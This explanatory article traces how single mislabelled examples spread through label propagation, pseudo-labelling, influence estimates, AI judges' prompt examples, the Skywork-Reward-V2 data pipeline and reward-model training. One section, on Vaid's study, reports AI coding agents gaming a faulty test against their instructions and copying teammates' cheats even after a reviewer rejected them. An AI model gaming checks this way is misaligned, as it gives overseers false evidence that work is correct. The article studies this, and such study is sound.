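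When labels are scarce, users set *α* close to 1 so that the labels reach distant items, but this also spreads mistakes further. In one of their tests, van Betteray and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen labels and an *α* of 0.99 to classify 280,000 images of handwritten digits, so each label determined the classification of about 2,800 images on average.

### Pseudo-labels and self-confirmation

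Pseudo-labelling uses a model instead of a graph to spread labels. Developers train the model on the human labels and run it on unlabelled items. They then treat its answers as labels (pseudo-labels), train on both kinds together, and repeat.

If the human labels include the mislabelled cartoon, the model learns from it and marks other copies as violations. In the next round, those copies become training examples with the same wrong label. Training on them makes the model more confident, although it has received no new evidence. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias, which they define as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels.

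In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 human labels left an error rate of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, a technique called mixup, lowered this to 7.2%. With only 500 human labels, mixup was not enough, and the error rate was 32.1%. The networks trained on batches of 100 images, so with 500 labels a typical batch contained about one image labelled by a person and 99 labelled by the model.

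Arazo and colleagues responded by setting a minimum number of human-labelled images in each batch. The model then trains on the human labels more often, including any that are wrong, so this helps only if the labels are right.

The more common defence is to discard uncertain guesses. In *FixMatch* (2020), Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues at Google introduced a method of the same name that keeps a pseudo-label only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.95. The model makes its guess on a lightly altered copy of an image, then trains to give the same answer on a heavily distorted copy. Later methods adjust the threshold for each class or during training, according to *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026). But a model that has fitted a wrong human label may confidently repeat it on other images, and a threshold doesn't remove confident mistakes.

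How much harm this does varies. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), the pseudo-labels that passed the filter were 94.6% accurate when people had labelled 1% of the images, and 97.7% accurate when they had labelled 40%. Wrong pseudo-labels were a smaller problem there than unhelpful ones. The filter accepted few images of the cloud types that the model still got wrong, so the extra training data mostly repeated what the model had already learned. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a small model for images and text became less accurate when it trained on its own consensus answers. The suggested explanation is that its seven attempts at each answer were too alike, so agreement between them was weak evidence that the answer was right, and early mistakes grew over the rounds. Mistakes can grow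 in a similar way in reinforcement learning when the majority answer is wrong.

Using several models helps with mistakes they do not share. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that pooling the predictions of several large pretrained vision models gave more reliable pseudo-labels, with less need for filtering. But if all the models trained on the same wrong human label, they may all repeat it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that labels borrowed from an outside model can also pass on that model's biases.

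*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that later training only slightly corrected early wrong pseudo-labels, and that better pseudo-labels helped more the earlier they arrived. This suggests that fixing the human label after the first rounds, without restarting training, may leave much of the damage in place.

### One label per class

In the extreme case, a classifier is trained with only one human label per class. Most experiments on this case are from 2020 to 2022 and use CIFAR-10. Their accuracy figures are outdated, but they still show how much can depend on one labeled example.

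Sohn and colleagues drew four random sets of ten images, one per class, and trained FixMatch four times on each. Accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 85.3%, with a median of 64.3%. Most of the variation was between sets. For example, all four models trained on the first set scored between 61% and 67%.

They then chose the ten images by how typical they were of their class. The most typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, images from the middle of the range gave 65%, and the least typical gave 10%, which is what guessing would achieve with ten classes. Every label was correct. (The ranking came from models trained on all the labels, so it explains the variation but would not help someone choosing which images to label.)

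*Reliable Label Bootstrapping for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes a method built for very few labels and tests it on three of the same sets. Its best version had an error rate of 8.5% with the most typical images, compared with 22% for FixMatch, but its error rate was still 78% with the least typical images.

Accuracy on a single class can vary even more than the average over all classes. *Empirical Perspectives on One-Shot Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment with six choices of labelled images. With some choices, the model recognised deer more than 90% of the time, and with others almost never. Even with the same ten labelled images, one training run recognised 94.8% of dogs and no cats, while another recognised 93.2% of cats and no dogs. Apparently there was a large cluster of similar animals, and small chance differences in training determined which label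 it received.

A few more labels make a large difference. *DP-SSL* (2021) reports accuracies between 61.3% and 83.7% for its method with one label per class. The average was 85.3% with two labels per class (standard deviation 3.1 points) and 89.8% with three (standard deviation 1.6 points).

None of these experiments used wrong labels, so they show how much depends on each label but don't measure the effect of a mistake. If a correct label on an odd-looking deer can leave a model unable to recognise deer, a wrong label should do at least as much damage, because a class with only one label would then have no correct example.

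### Reach in a fitted model

Kernel regression is a simple kind of trained model in which each label's effect can be calculated exactly. Its prediction for a new item *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *k*(*x*)ᵀ(*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*y*

Here *y* lists the labels, *k*(*x*) lists the new item's similarity to each labelled item, and *K* holds the similarities between the labelled items. The ridge term *λ* stops the model from fitting every label exactly. The prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and the inverse divides the weight among labelled items that resemble each other.

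Suppose again that +1 means "harmless" and −1 means "violation", the ridge term is 0.1, and the new item has a similarity of 0.9 to a labelled one. If that is the only labelled item, its label has a weight of 0.9 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. If the reviewer mistakenly labels that harmless item a violation, the prediction for the new item changes from +0.82 to −0.82, a shift of about 1.64.

Now suppose people have separately labelled 11 identical items. Each label has a weight of 0.9 / (11 + 0.1), or about 0.08, and flipping one shifts the prediction by about 0.16, from +0.89 to +0.73. The decision stays the same unless at least six of the 11 labels are wrong.

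With *n* identical labelled items and a similarity of *s* to the new one, flipping one label shifts the prediction by

2*s* / (*n* + *λ*)

Sparse labelling makes *n* small, which removes the neighbours that would offset a mistake. Copying labels has the same effect, even when the training set is large. If a person labels one of the 11 items and software copies that label to the other ten, flipping the human label flips all 11, and the prediction moves from +0.89 to −0.89.

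| How the training labels came about | Prediction if the human label in question is right | Prediction if it is wrong | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labelled item | +0.82 | −0.82 | 1.64 |
| 11 items, each labelled by a person | +0.89 | +0.73 | 0.16 |
| 11 items, one labelled by a person and ten copied from it | +0.89 | −0.89 | 1.78 |

The copied labels also strengthen the wrong prediction slightly, from −0.82 with a lone label to −0.89, which is a small example of self-confirmation. A developer who sees only the finished data cannot tell the last two rows apart, because both contain 11 matching labels.

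### The influence function

Large neural networks do not have such a convenient formula. The obvious way to measure a label's effect is to remove the item, retrain the model and compare, but doing this for every item would take as many training runs as there are items. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

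*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *z* is a training example and *z*′ is the case whose outcome someone wants to explain. *L* is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the loss on *z* would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves as the parameters move. If many other examples constrain the same parameters, the curvature is high and removing one example moves them little. A positive score means that removing *z* would increase the loss on *z*′, so *z* was helping. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated change.

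We can check this estimate on the kernel example by applying it to the prediction instead of the loss. With 11 separately labelled items, one of them wrong, removing the wrong label would raise the prediction by 0.161, and the influence function gives a fairly close estimate of 0.147. With one wrong label and no neighbours, removing it would move the prediction by 0.82, from −0.82 to 0, but the influence function estimates only 0.07, about one-eleventh of the actual change. The estimate is too small because the model has already fitted the lone label almost perfectly, so the label's gradient is close to zero, and because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight, not the removal of the only label. At least in this example, the estimate is least accurate for the labels whose effects reach furthest.

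Copied labels cause a different problem. If ten of the 11 labels are copies of a wrong one, removing only the original changes the prediction by less than 0.001, because the copies remain. Even an exact calculation of the original's influence would therefore give a value near zero, although that label determined the prediction. Measuring its full effect would require knowing which labels were copied from it and removing them all together. Sindlinger and colleagues mention the more general weakness that measures based on removing one example can miss the effects of groups.

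The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. The result of removing an example and retraining depends partly on chance factors, such as the order of the data. The Hessian of a language model is far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations.

To test these methods on language models, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on a full text dataset and one on the same dataset without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the full model learned the fact or pattern, the missing sentences must have taught it, and a good method should rank them highly. On average, the three methods they tested ranked relevant examples highly, but those examples did not always contain the fact or pattern. They also cite earlier work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters,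 in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still call identifying which data most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem".

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that bears more directly on wrong labels. In four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they looked for the training examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. They then kept the questions and rewrote the answers in 2.5% of the training data. This shifted the behaviour strongly in whichever direction they chose,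 and more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

The kernel example has the same pattern. Removing one of 11 correct labels changes the prediction by less than 0.001, while flipping it changes the prediction by 0.16, about 200 times as much. A developer who concludes that some examples hardly matter because deleting them changes little could badly underestimate the effect of mislabeling them.

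### Single labels that decide single images

The clearest measurement of how often one label matters in a large dataset comes from *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020). Instead of using the influence formula, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained each model on a random 70% of the training images. For any training image and test image, they could then compare the models trained with that training image to those trained without it. The training image's influence was the difference in how often the two groups classified the test image correctly.

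An influence counted as significant if it was at least 15 percentage points and the training image was also memorised, meaning that models got its label right at least 25 percentage points more often when they had trained on it. By this measure, 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, depended strongly on particular training images, and 1,298 of them depended on just one. The share was 8.88% on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with fewer images per class, and 0.33% on MNIST, which has thousands of examples of each handwritten digit.

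The strongest influences, above 40 points, were nearly always between near-duplicates or images from the same set of photographs. More than 80% of influences were weaker, usually between images that looked alike but came from different sets. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%.

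They counted only pairs from the same class, where the training image helped. The 2.92% therefore measures how often a single label decides an outcome, not the harm from wrong labels. But the same dependence would hurt a test image if the one training image closely resembling it had the wrong label. The threshold also leaves out weaker effects that could add up.

Feldman and Zhang's explanation for memorisation suggests why it is hard to stop a network from learning wrong labels. Many classes contain rare types with only one or two examples, such as an unusual breed or a strange camera angle. To classify those types correctly, a network has to learn from a single label that the rest of the data does not support. A mislabelled image also has an unsupported label, so the network can't distinguish it from a rare example. A training method that ignored all such labels would avoid some errors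 but fail to learn the rare types.

### Tolerance of random errors

These findings seem to conflict with a well-known result. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised over 90% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for each correct one, accuracy was above 85%.

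With ten digits, about a tenth of the random labels are right by chance. Out of every 101 labels for the digit 7, about 11 are therefore "7", and each of the nine wrong digits has about 10. With enough data, the network learns the correct label despite its small lead, because the wrong labels are split about evenly among nine digits. To reach 90% accuracy, the networks needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

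Rolnick and colleagues also tried wrong labels that favoured particular digits. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. But in all these tests, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the image's class, so no kind of 7 was more likely to be mislabelled than any other.

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) confined the errors to a subgroup. They sorted CIFAR-10 into two classes, animals and objects, and relabelled a random 30% of the cats as objects, which made only 3% of all the labels wrong. They trained a network until it fitted every training label and then tested it on new images. It called roughly 30% of the new cats objects and classified other animals much as before. The network had never received the label "cat", yet it reproduced the mislabelling in about the same group and at about the same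 rate as in the training data. They found the same kind of behaviour in kernel methods and decision trees, and called it distributional generalization.

At first this appears to contradict the result on random noise, since 70% of the cats still had the correct label and should have outvoted the rest. The main difference is how closely the model fits individual labels. Nakkiran and Bansal trained their models to fit every label, including the wrong ones. The simplest such model gives each new item the label of its single nearest neighbour, and for that model they proved a version of their result. If 30% of cats have the wrong label, the nearest cat to a new one has about a 30% chance of being wrong. A model that averages over many neighbours can recover the majority label. Rolnick and colleagues repeated the same image with many conflicting labels in most of their tests, so their networks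 could not fit every label and had to settle on something like an average. (A check with different images gave nearly the same accuracy, so repetition was probably not essential.)

The next table shows this effect in an idealised model that takes a majority vote among the nearest labelled neighbours. In the middle column, each neighbour's label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong. In the last column, software has copied all the neighbours' labels from one human label, which has a 30% chance of being wrong.

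| Neighbours that vote | Chance of a wrong decision, independent labels | Chance of a wrong decision, copied labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 30% |
| 101 | less than 0.01% | 30% |

A classifier's tolerance of random label noise therefore depends on having independent labels near each item and averaging over them. More training data helps if it adds new human judgments, not just copies of existing ones.

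Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured what happens when labels are wrong in the same way. They trained a model to choose between named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. With 2,818 training examples and no altered labels, the model scored 86.9%. They then replaced some labels, either with a random wrong option or with the wrong option the model was already most likely to confuse with the right one.

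| Altered labels | Replacement | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20% | The most easily confused option | −7.4 |

When 20% of labels were wrong, consistent errors lowered performance more than twice as much as random ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri chose the confusable options partly by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the gap. A language model wrote all the examples and labels, so the experiment does not measure human mistakes.

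Rolnick and colleagues had found no extra harm from wrong labels that favoured easily confused classes. But they added wrong labels to a fixed set of correct ones, while Khan and Misri replaced correct labels in a much smaller dataset. Rolnick and colleagues observed that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones.

Human labelling errors tend to depend on the item being labelled, which is the more harmful kind of error. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) distinguishes errors that depend on the class, as when annotators call wolves huskies at a steady rate, from errors that depend on the item, as when they misread a blurry X-ray. According to *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), the assumption that errors don't depend on the individual item often fails in practice. Consistent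 with this, Chew and colleagues found that annotators make far more errors on ambiguous items. If reviewers misread one style of political cartoon as praise for criminals, most of the labels on cartoons similar to a new one in that style will be wrong, and averaging over them will make the classifier more consistent in its mistake.

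## Human labels used as examples for an AI judge

Operators can use human labels to guide an AI judge without further training by putting labelled examples in its prompt, and can change its later decisions by replacing an example. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, built at Meta to screen prompts for generative AI. Retraining a classifier typically takes days to weeks, but changes to this system's examples take effect within minutes to hours, so a wrong label can affect its decisions just as quickly.

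A few human labels can substantially change a judge's decisions. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested automated judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels probably helped because they show where the assessors drew the lines between grades, which the written guidelines leave open. If one of those four labels is wrong, the judge may misplace a line between grades for every passage on the topic.

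### Fixed and retrieved examples

Operators can use the same examples in every prompt or retrieve the examples most similar to each case. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares these approaches using decisions by moderators of the social network Bluesky. One version uses ten random posts for each label. Another uses the ten most typical posts for each label, meaning those closest to the label's average embedding. A third retrieves the ten posts most similar to the one under review.

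If an AI judge uses a fixed set of examples, a wrong label in that set is in the prompt for every decision. Choosing typical posts as examples gives some protection, because a single mislabelled post will usually be far from the average for its label. It gives much less protection if moderators have mislabelled a group of similar posts, because these shift the average.

A wrong label in a retrieval library affects only the cases near it. Chen and colleagues' library holds 3,484 safe prompts and 3,566 unsafe ones, and for each new prompt the system retrieves the two nearest of each. An average safe example therefore appears in about one prompt in 1,700. Over a million decisions, it would appear about 570 times, while an example in a fixed set would appear every time. These numbers are upper limits on how many decisions a wrong label directly changes, because many would be the same without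 it.

The wrong label can also cause an example to be retrieved for more prompts. Suppose the library lists a harmless prompt about carving a pumpkin as unsafe. Few unsafe examples involve kitchens, so this one could be among the two nearest "unsafe" examples for a large share of harmless requests about cooking. If it were labelled correctly, it would have to compete with many other harmless kitchen prompts for the two safe places. Chen and colleagues did not measure this effect, but it follows from retrieving a set number of examples for each label.

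Limiting each human label's influence to similar items would help contain mistakes. In the moderation system that *Case as Judge* (2026) describes, each labelled case has its own similarity threshold and counts only towards decisions on items within it. The thresholds reflect how strongly a case's content indicates a risk, but an operator could also tighten them for doubtful labels so that those labels affect fewer decisions.

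### How far judges follow wrong labels

Chen and colleagues tested their system by reversing every label in the library and removing the examples' written explanations. The classifier then called 99.49% of safe prompts unsafe, but only 12.29% of unsafe prompts safe. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3, which had already learned to recognise harmful content. In a system like this, a mistaken "violation" label would probably spread much further than a mistaken "safe" label.

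The test reversed all the labels at once, so it measured the effect of a completely wrong library, not of one mistake. Chen and colleagues had also trained their classifier to use retrieved examples, and models without that training may be more resistant to wrong labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swapped labels such as "positive" and "negative" on examples, and concluded that such examples cannot make small language models flip their own labels.

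Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested smaller amounts of error. Decision models take a text and a list of options, such as the possible topics of a customer's question, and return a probability for each option. Most of the tests used a commercial model called Jev. In one test, Jev classified easy items correctly about 92% of the time when the prompt for each item included three correctly labelled examples. Bodner then changed some of the examples' labels.

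| Wrong labels among the three examples | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 38.2 |

One wrong label did little harm when the other two were correct. The second wrong label caused a further drop of 8.5 points, and the third a further drop of almost 27. This resembles the kernel example, in which a wrong label mattered most when it had no correct neighbours.

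Bodner also separated the effect of losing a correct example from that of adding a wrong one. Deleting correct examples reduced performance by 13.1 points less, on average, than giving them wrong labels. An operator who doubts a label therefore usually does better to drop the example than to keep it. When several labels were wrong, performance was 13.2 points lower if they all gave the same wrong option than if they gave different ones.

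In a more realistic test, Bodner changed labels in the whole pool from which the software retrieved examples. With 30% of labels wrong, Jev lost 3.9 points if the wrong labels were random and 7.0 if they named options similar to the correct ones. Six other decision models lost an average of 12.6 points with the similar options, and four did worse than with no examples. With 10% wrong, Jev lost 1.8 points but was 8.1 points better than without examples. A library with a few mistakes can therefore be well worth using, although it may help on some cases and cause errors on others. Jev lost 15.5 points on items where it had been unsure without examples, and 5.3 where it had been confident.

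Correcting the labels on a random tenth of the pool recovered 0.7 points, about a tenth of the loss. Correcting the tenth that the software retrieved most often recovered 1.0 points, though the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

Bodner's results seem to conflict with earlier research, which found that giving examples random labels sometimes makes little difference. This may be because of how similar the examples are to the case being judged. A model can copy the label from a closely matching example, whereas examples on unrelated subjects mainly show it what kind of answer to give.

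The balance of labels in a judge's examples can shift its decisions, even when the examples are unrelated to what it is judging. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small language model accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers the same and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt.

| Labels on the four examples | Answers accepted, first dataset | Answers accepted, second dataset |
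|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (two sets) | 55.0–55.5% | 61.5–66.0% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

None of the example labels was deliberately wrong. But in a balanced set of four, mistakenly changing one "reject" to "accept" would produce the same three-to-one split in favor of "accept", and this would affect every decision the judge makes. The evidence is fairly weak because only one set had mostly "accept" labels, and that set also had a different mix of questions. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix is unlikely to explain such a large jump.

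Their judge moved towards "accept", while Chen and colleagues' classifier moved towards "unsafe". The proposed explanation in both cases is that the model already leaned that way. If so, an operator could identify the most dangerous labelling mistakes by running the judge without examples and checking which way it errs.

### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

In many pipelines, the judge's decisions, including those affected by a wrong label, become training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one such pipeline, used at the company Skywork AI to produce preference pairs for training reward models. They collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million.

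People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of these pairs. The number may be much lower, since fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The pipeline therefore kept between 50 and 325 pairs for each human label.

The first stage of Liu and colleagues' method is a loop that runs eight times. Annotators verify some pairs to form the gold set, and language models label others to form the silver set. The researchers train a reward model on the silver set, test it on the gold set, and keep the version that agrees with the most human labels.

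The next step looks for the reward model's weak spots. For each gold pair, the reward model gives a probability *p* that the answer the annotator chose is the better one. Software then pulls *k* similar pairs from a pool of unverified ones, where

*k* = 8 if *p* ≤ 0.5, and *k* = 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, if *p* > 0.5

So a pair that the reward model gets wrong brings in eight others, while a pair it gets right with 90% confidence brings in one. The software measures similarity by comparing embeddings of each pair's conversation and of a description of what a good answer needs. It does not compare the two answers.

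Several language models then act as judges and label the new pairs. Their prompts include up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. Each model judges a pair several times, and the pipeline combines the judgments, first within each model and then across models. The new labels join the silver set, and the loop starts again. This stage produced roughly a million pairs.

The second stage involves no people. It handles the remaining tens of millions of pairs, which already have labels from their original datasets. If the best reward model from the first stage agrees with a pair's label, the pair keeps that label. Otherwise the AI judges label it, again with gold pairs in their prompts. Liu and colleagues also train a gold reward model on only the human-verified pairs and use it for another check. They keep a pair if its original label agrees with the gold reward model and with either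 the judges or the best reward model.

The human labels improved the results. In tests on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3, and adding similar gold pairs to the judges' prompts gained 0.9. In a separate test, human labels added 0.4 points when the annotators saw only the conversation and the answers, and 3.2 when they followed a full protocol with search engines and AI assistants.

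Liu and colleagues also ran all eight rounds without human guidance, on an earlier version of the data. That run's final score was 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the pipeline with human labels. These gains come from the design as a whole, and they did not test the effect of putting a wrong label into the gold set.

### One wrong label in the pipeline

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer correctly warns against it, and the other wrongly reassures the user in a friendly tone. An annotator marks the reassuring answer as better, and the pair enters the gold set.

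The current reward model correctly favors the warning, giving it a 90% chance of being the better answer. But the label favors the other answer, so *p* is 0.1 and the pipeline counts this as the reward model's error. The pipeline then pulls eight similar pairs from the pool, whereas the right label would have given a *p* of 0.9 and pulled only one. A search for the reward model's mistakes therefore also finds the annotators' mistakes, and it gathers the most new pairs around them. If the reward model disagreed with the label in all eight rounds, the label could bring in up to 64 pairs.

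The AI judges then label those pairs. Because the software chose the pairs for their similarity to the mislabelled one, the judges' prompts are likely to include the mislabelled pair as an example. Bodner's results suggest that it will change few decisions if the other examples are correct comparisons of medical answers. It could change more if it is the only example about medicines, although a strong language model may well still give the right answer. Using several models protects less than it seems to, because the same wrong example can be in all their prompts.

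Any wrong labels that result go into the silver set, and the next reward model trains on them. If that model learns to favour reassurance over warnings, it will agree with the mistaken gold label, which is also used to grade it, so its measured accuracy will rise even though the model is worse. One pair in 100,000 will almost never decide which version Liu and colleagues keep, but a few hundred pairs with the same mistake might if two versions have similar scores. The pipeline also stops pulling eight pairs for this label once the model agrees with it, just as it would if a real weakness had been fixed.

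In the second stage, the wrong label can affect every check. The gold reward model trained on it directly, the best reward model trained on silver labels that the error influenced, and the AI judges' prompts may include the wrong label. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers. A correctly labelled pair about medicines might fail the checks and be among the 14 million that the pipeline discarded. For one experimental model, Liu and colleagues also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, which would make this correct label wrong.

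A single mistake would probably fade at one of these steps, because other gold pairs would outweigh it. Mistakes that many annotators share are more worrying, and language models could introduce them. Models wrote the guidelines for judging each pair, and annotators could consult models before deciding. For many factual questions, a model had checked the answers before an annotator read them. Some of the same models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also served as AI judges. If these models make the same error about a medicine, the human and machine labels could both contain it and therefore agree.

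Liu and colleagues report that judges with retrieved gold examples matched the gold labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 75% and 63% for language models alone. But this test treats the gold labels as correct, so a judge gets credit for reproducing a wrong one. In a separate, more informative check, people reviewed samples from the second stage and agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. This is good evidence that the pipeline removes more errors than it adds overall, but a random sample could easily miss clusters of errors around particular gold labels.

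### Copying a rejected example

The label on an example shows a judge what to decide. AI agents that do the work themselves can also copy the example, even when its label marks it as bad. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, but agents could report the faulty test instead. In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked accepted or rejected.

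The faulty test acted much like a wrong human label, because the automatic check accepted cheating and rejected correct code. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who next saw them (34%) cheated anyway. It is hard to know how much of this came from seeing the cheat, because in another experiment 33% of agents cheated with an empty record after the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

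Most agents copied a cheat marked rejected, and nearly all copied the same cheat when it was marked accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%. The verdict therefore affected copying, but for most agents the example mattered more.

Vaid suggests that the record showed agents a working method and also that using it was allowed. A judge doesn't need such a method, so these results may not carry over to AI judges. The behaviour also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

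The results suggest that if agents read earlier work along with its grades, operators who correct a bad example's grade may leave much of its influence in place. Deleting the example might work better, but Vaid left that for future research.

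## Wrong labels in reward models and reinforcement learning

A bank or a classifier applies old labels to existing items. A reward model also affects what another model writes, because developers use its scores to train that model to give high-scoring answers more often. If a wrong label raises the score of a bad kind of answer, the trained model may produce more of that kind.

### The Bradley–Terry loss and a flipped pair

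Most reward models learn from preference pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the gap between two scores sets the probability that answer A is better than answer B:

*P*(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which for each pair is

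loss = −ln *P*(the answer labelled better is better)

Each pair pushes the model to change the gap with a strength equal to the size of this loss's slope, which is 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability the model currently gives to the labelled answer.

Suppose the model already gives the truly better answer a 90% chance. A correct label widens the gap with a strength of 0.1. If the annotator flipped the label, the model gives the labelled answer only a 10% chance, so the pair narrows the gap with a strength of 0.9, nine times that of the correct label. If the model had been 99% sure, the wrong label would be 99 times as strong as the right one. The formula gives the most weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label, which is useful when the labels are right, but it gives the same weight to annotators' mistakes.

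Other labels can limit how far a wrong label moves the score. If people label the same pair many times and a share *ε* of the labels is flipped, the effects of the correct and flipped labels cancel when (1 − *ε*)(1 − *P*) = *εP*, which gives *P* = 1 − *ε*. With one label in ten flipped, *P* settles at 90% and the model still ranks the answers correctly. If a pair's only label is flipped and there are no similar pairs, the formula allows the model to reverse the order.

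The wrong label also changes the scores of answers that nobody compared. A very simple reward model might score answers on two features, giving 2.2 points for a safety warning and none for a friendly tone. In the earlier pair about two medicines, the annotator preferred friendly reassurance to a plain, correct warning. One training step on this label (far larger than a real one) would take 0.45 points from warnings and add 0.45 to friendliness.

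| Comparison | Before the step | After a correct label | After a flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines: plain warning beats friendly reassurance | 90% | 91% | 79% |
| Ladders: plain warning beats friendly reassurance | 90% | 91% | 79% |
| Ladders: friendly warning beats plain warning | 50% | 49% | 61% |

The scores for answers about ladders change because this model has no feature for the subject. A real reward model has many learned features, some of which do reflect the subject, so the effect is usually strongest on similar answers. For a small training step of size *η*, the change in a new answer's score is approximately

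*η* × (1 − *P*) × (*k*(new, chosen) − *k*(new, rejected))

Here *k* measures similarity, as in the kernel example, and "chosen" and "rejected" are the two answers in the labelled pair. A new answer's score rises if it resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. In a pipeline such as Skywork-Reward-V2, the flipped pair may also influence the labels of similar pairs, which would then shift scores in the same direction.

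### Selecting answers that score too high

Developers use a reward model to find the answers with the highest scores, and overrated answers are concentrated there. A model that misjudges only 2% of all answers can therefore misjudge a larger share of the ones developers select.

The simplest method is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 2% of candidate answers have a feature, such as friendly reassurance about medicines, that makes them always outscore answers without it. The chance of selecting an answer with that feature from *n* candidates is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

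| Candidates generated | Chance that the selected answer has the overrated feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 256 | 99% |

Generating more candidates normally improves the result, but here it makes the error more likely to appear. The opposite error does much less damage. If 2% of answers always lose when they shouldn't, selection takes the best of the rest, which does little harm unless those answers were the only good ones.

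Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the model that writes the answers. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If one answer in a group of eight has the overrated feature and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

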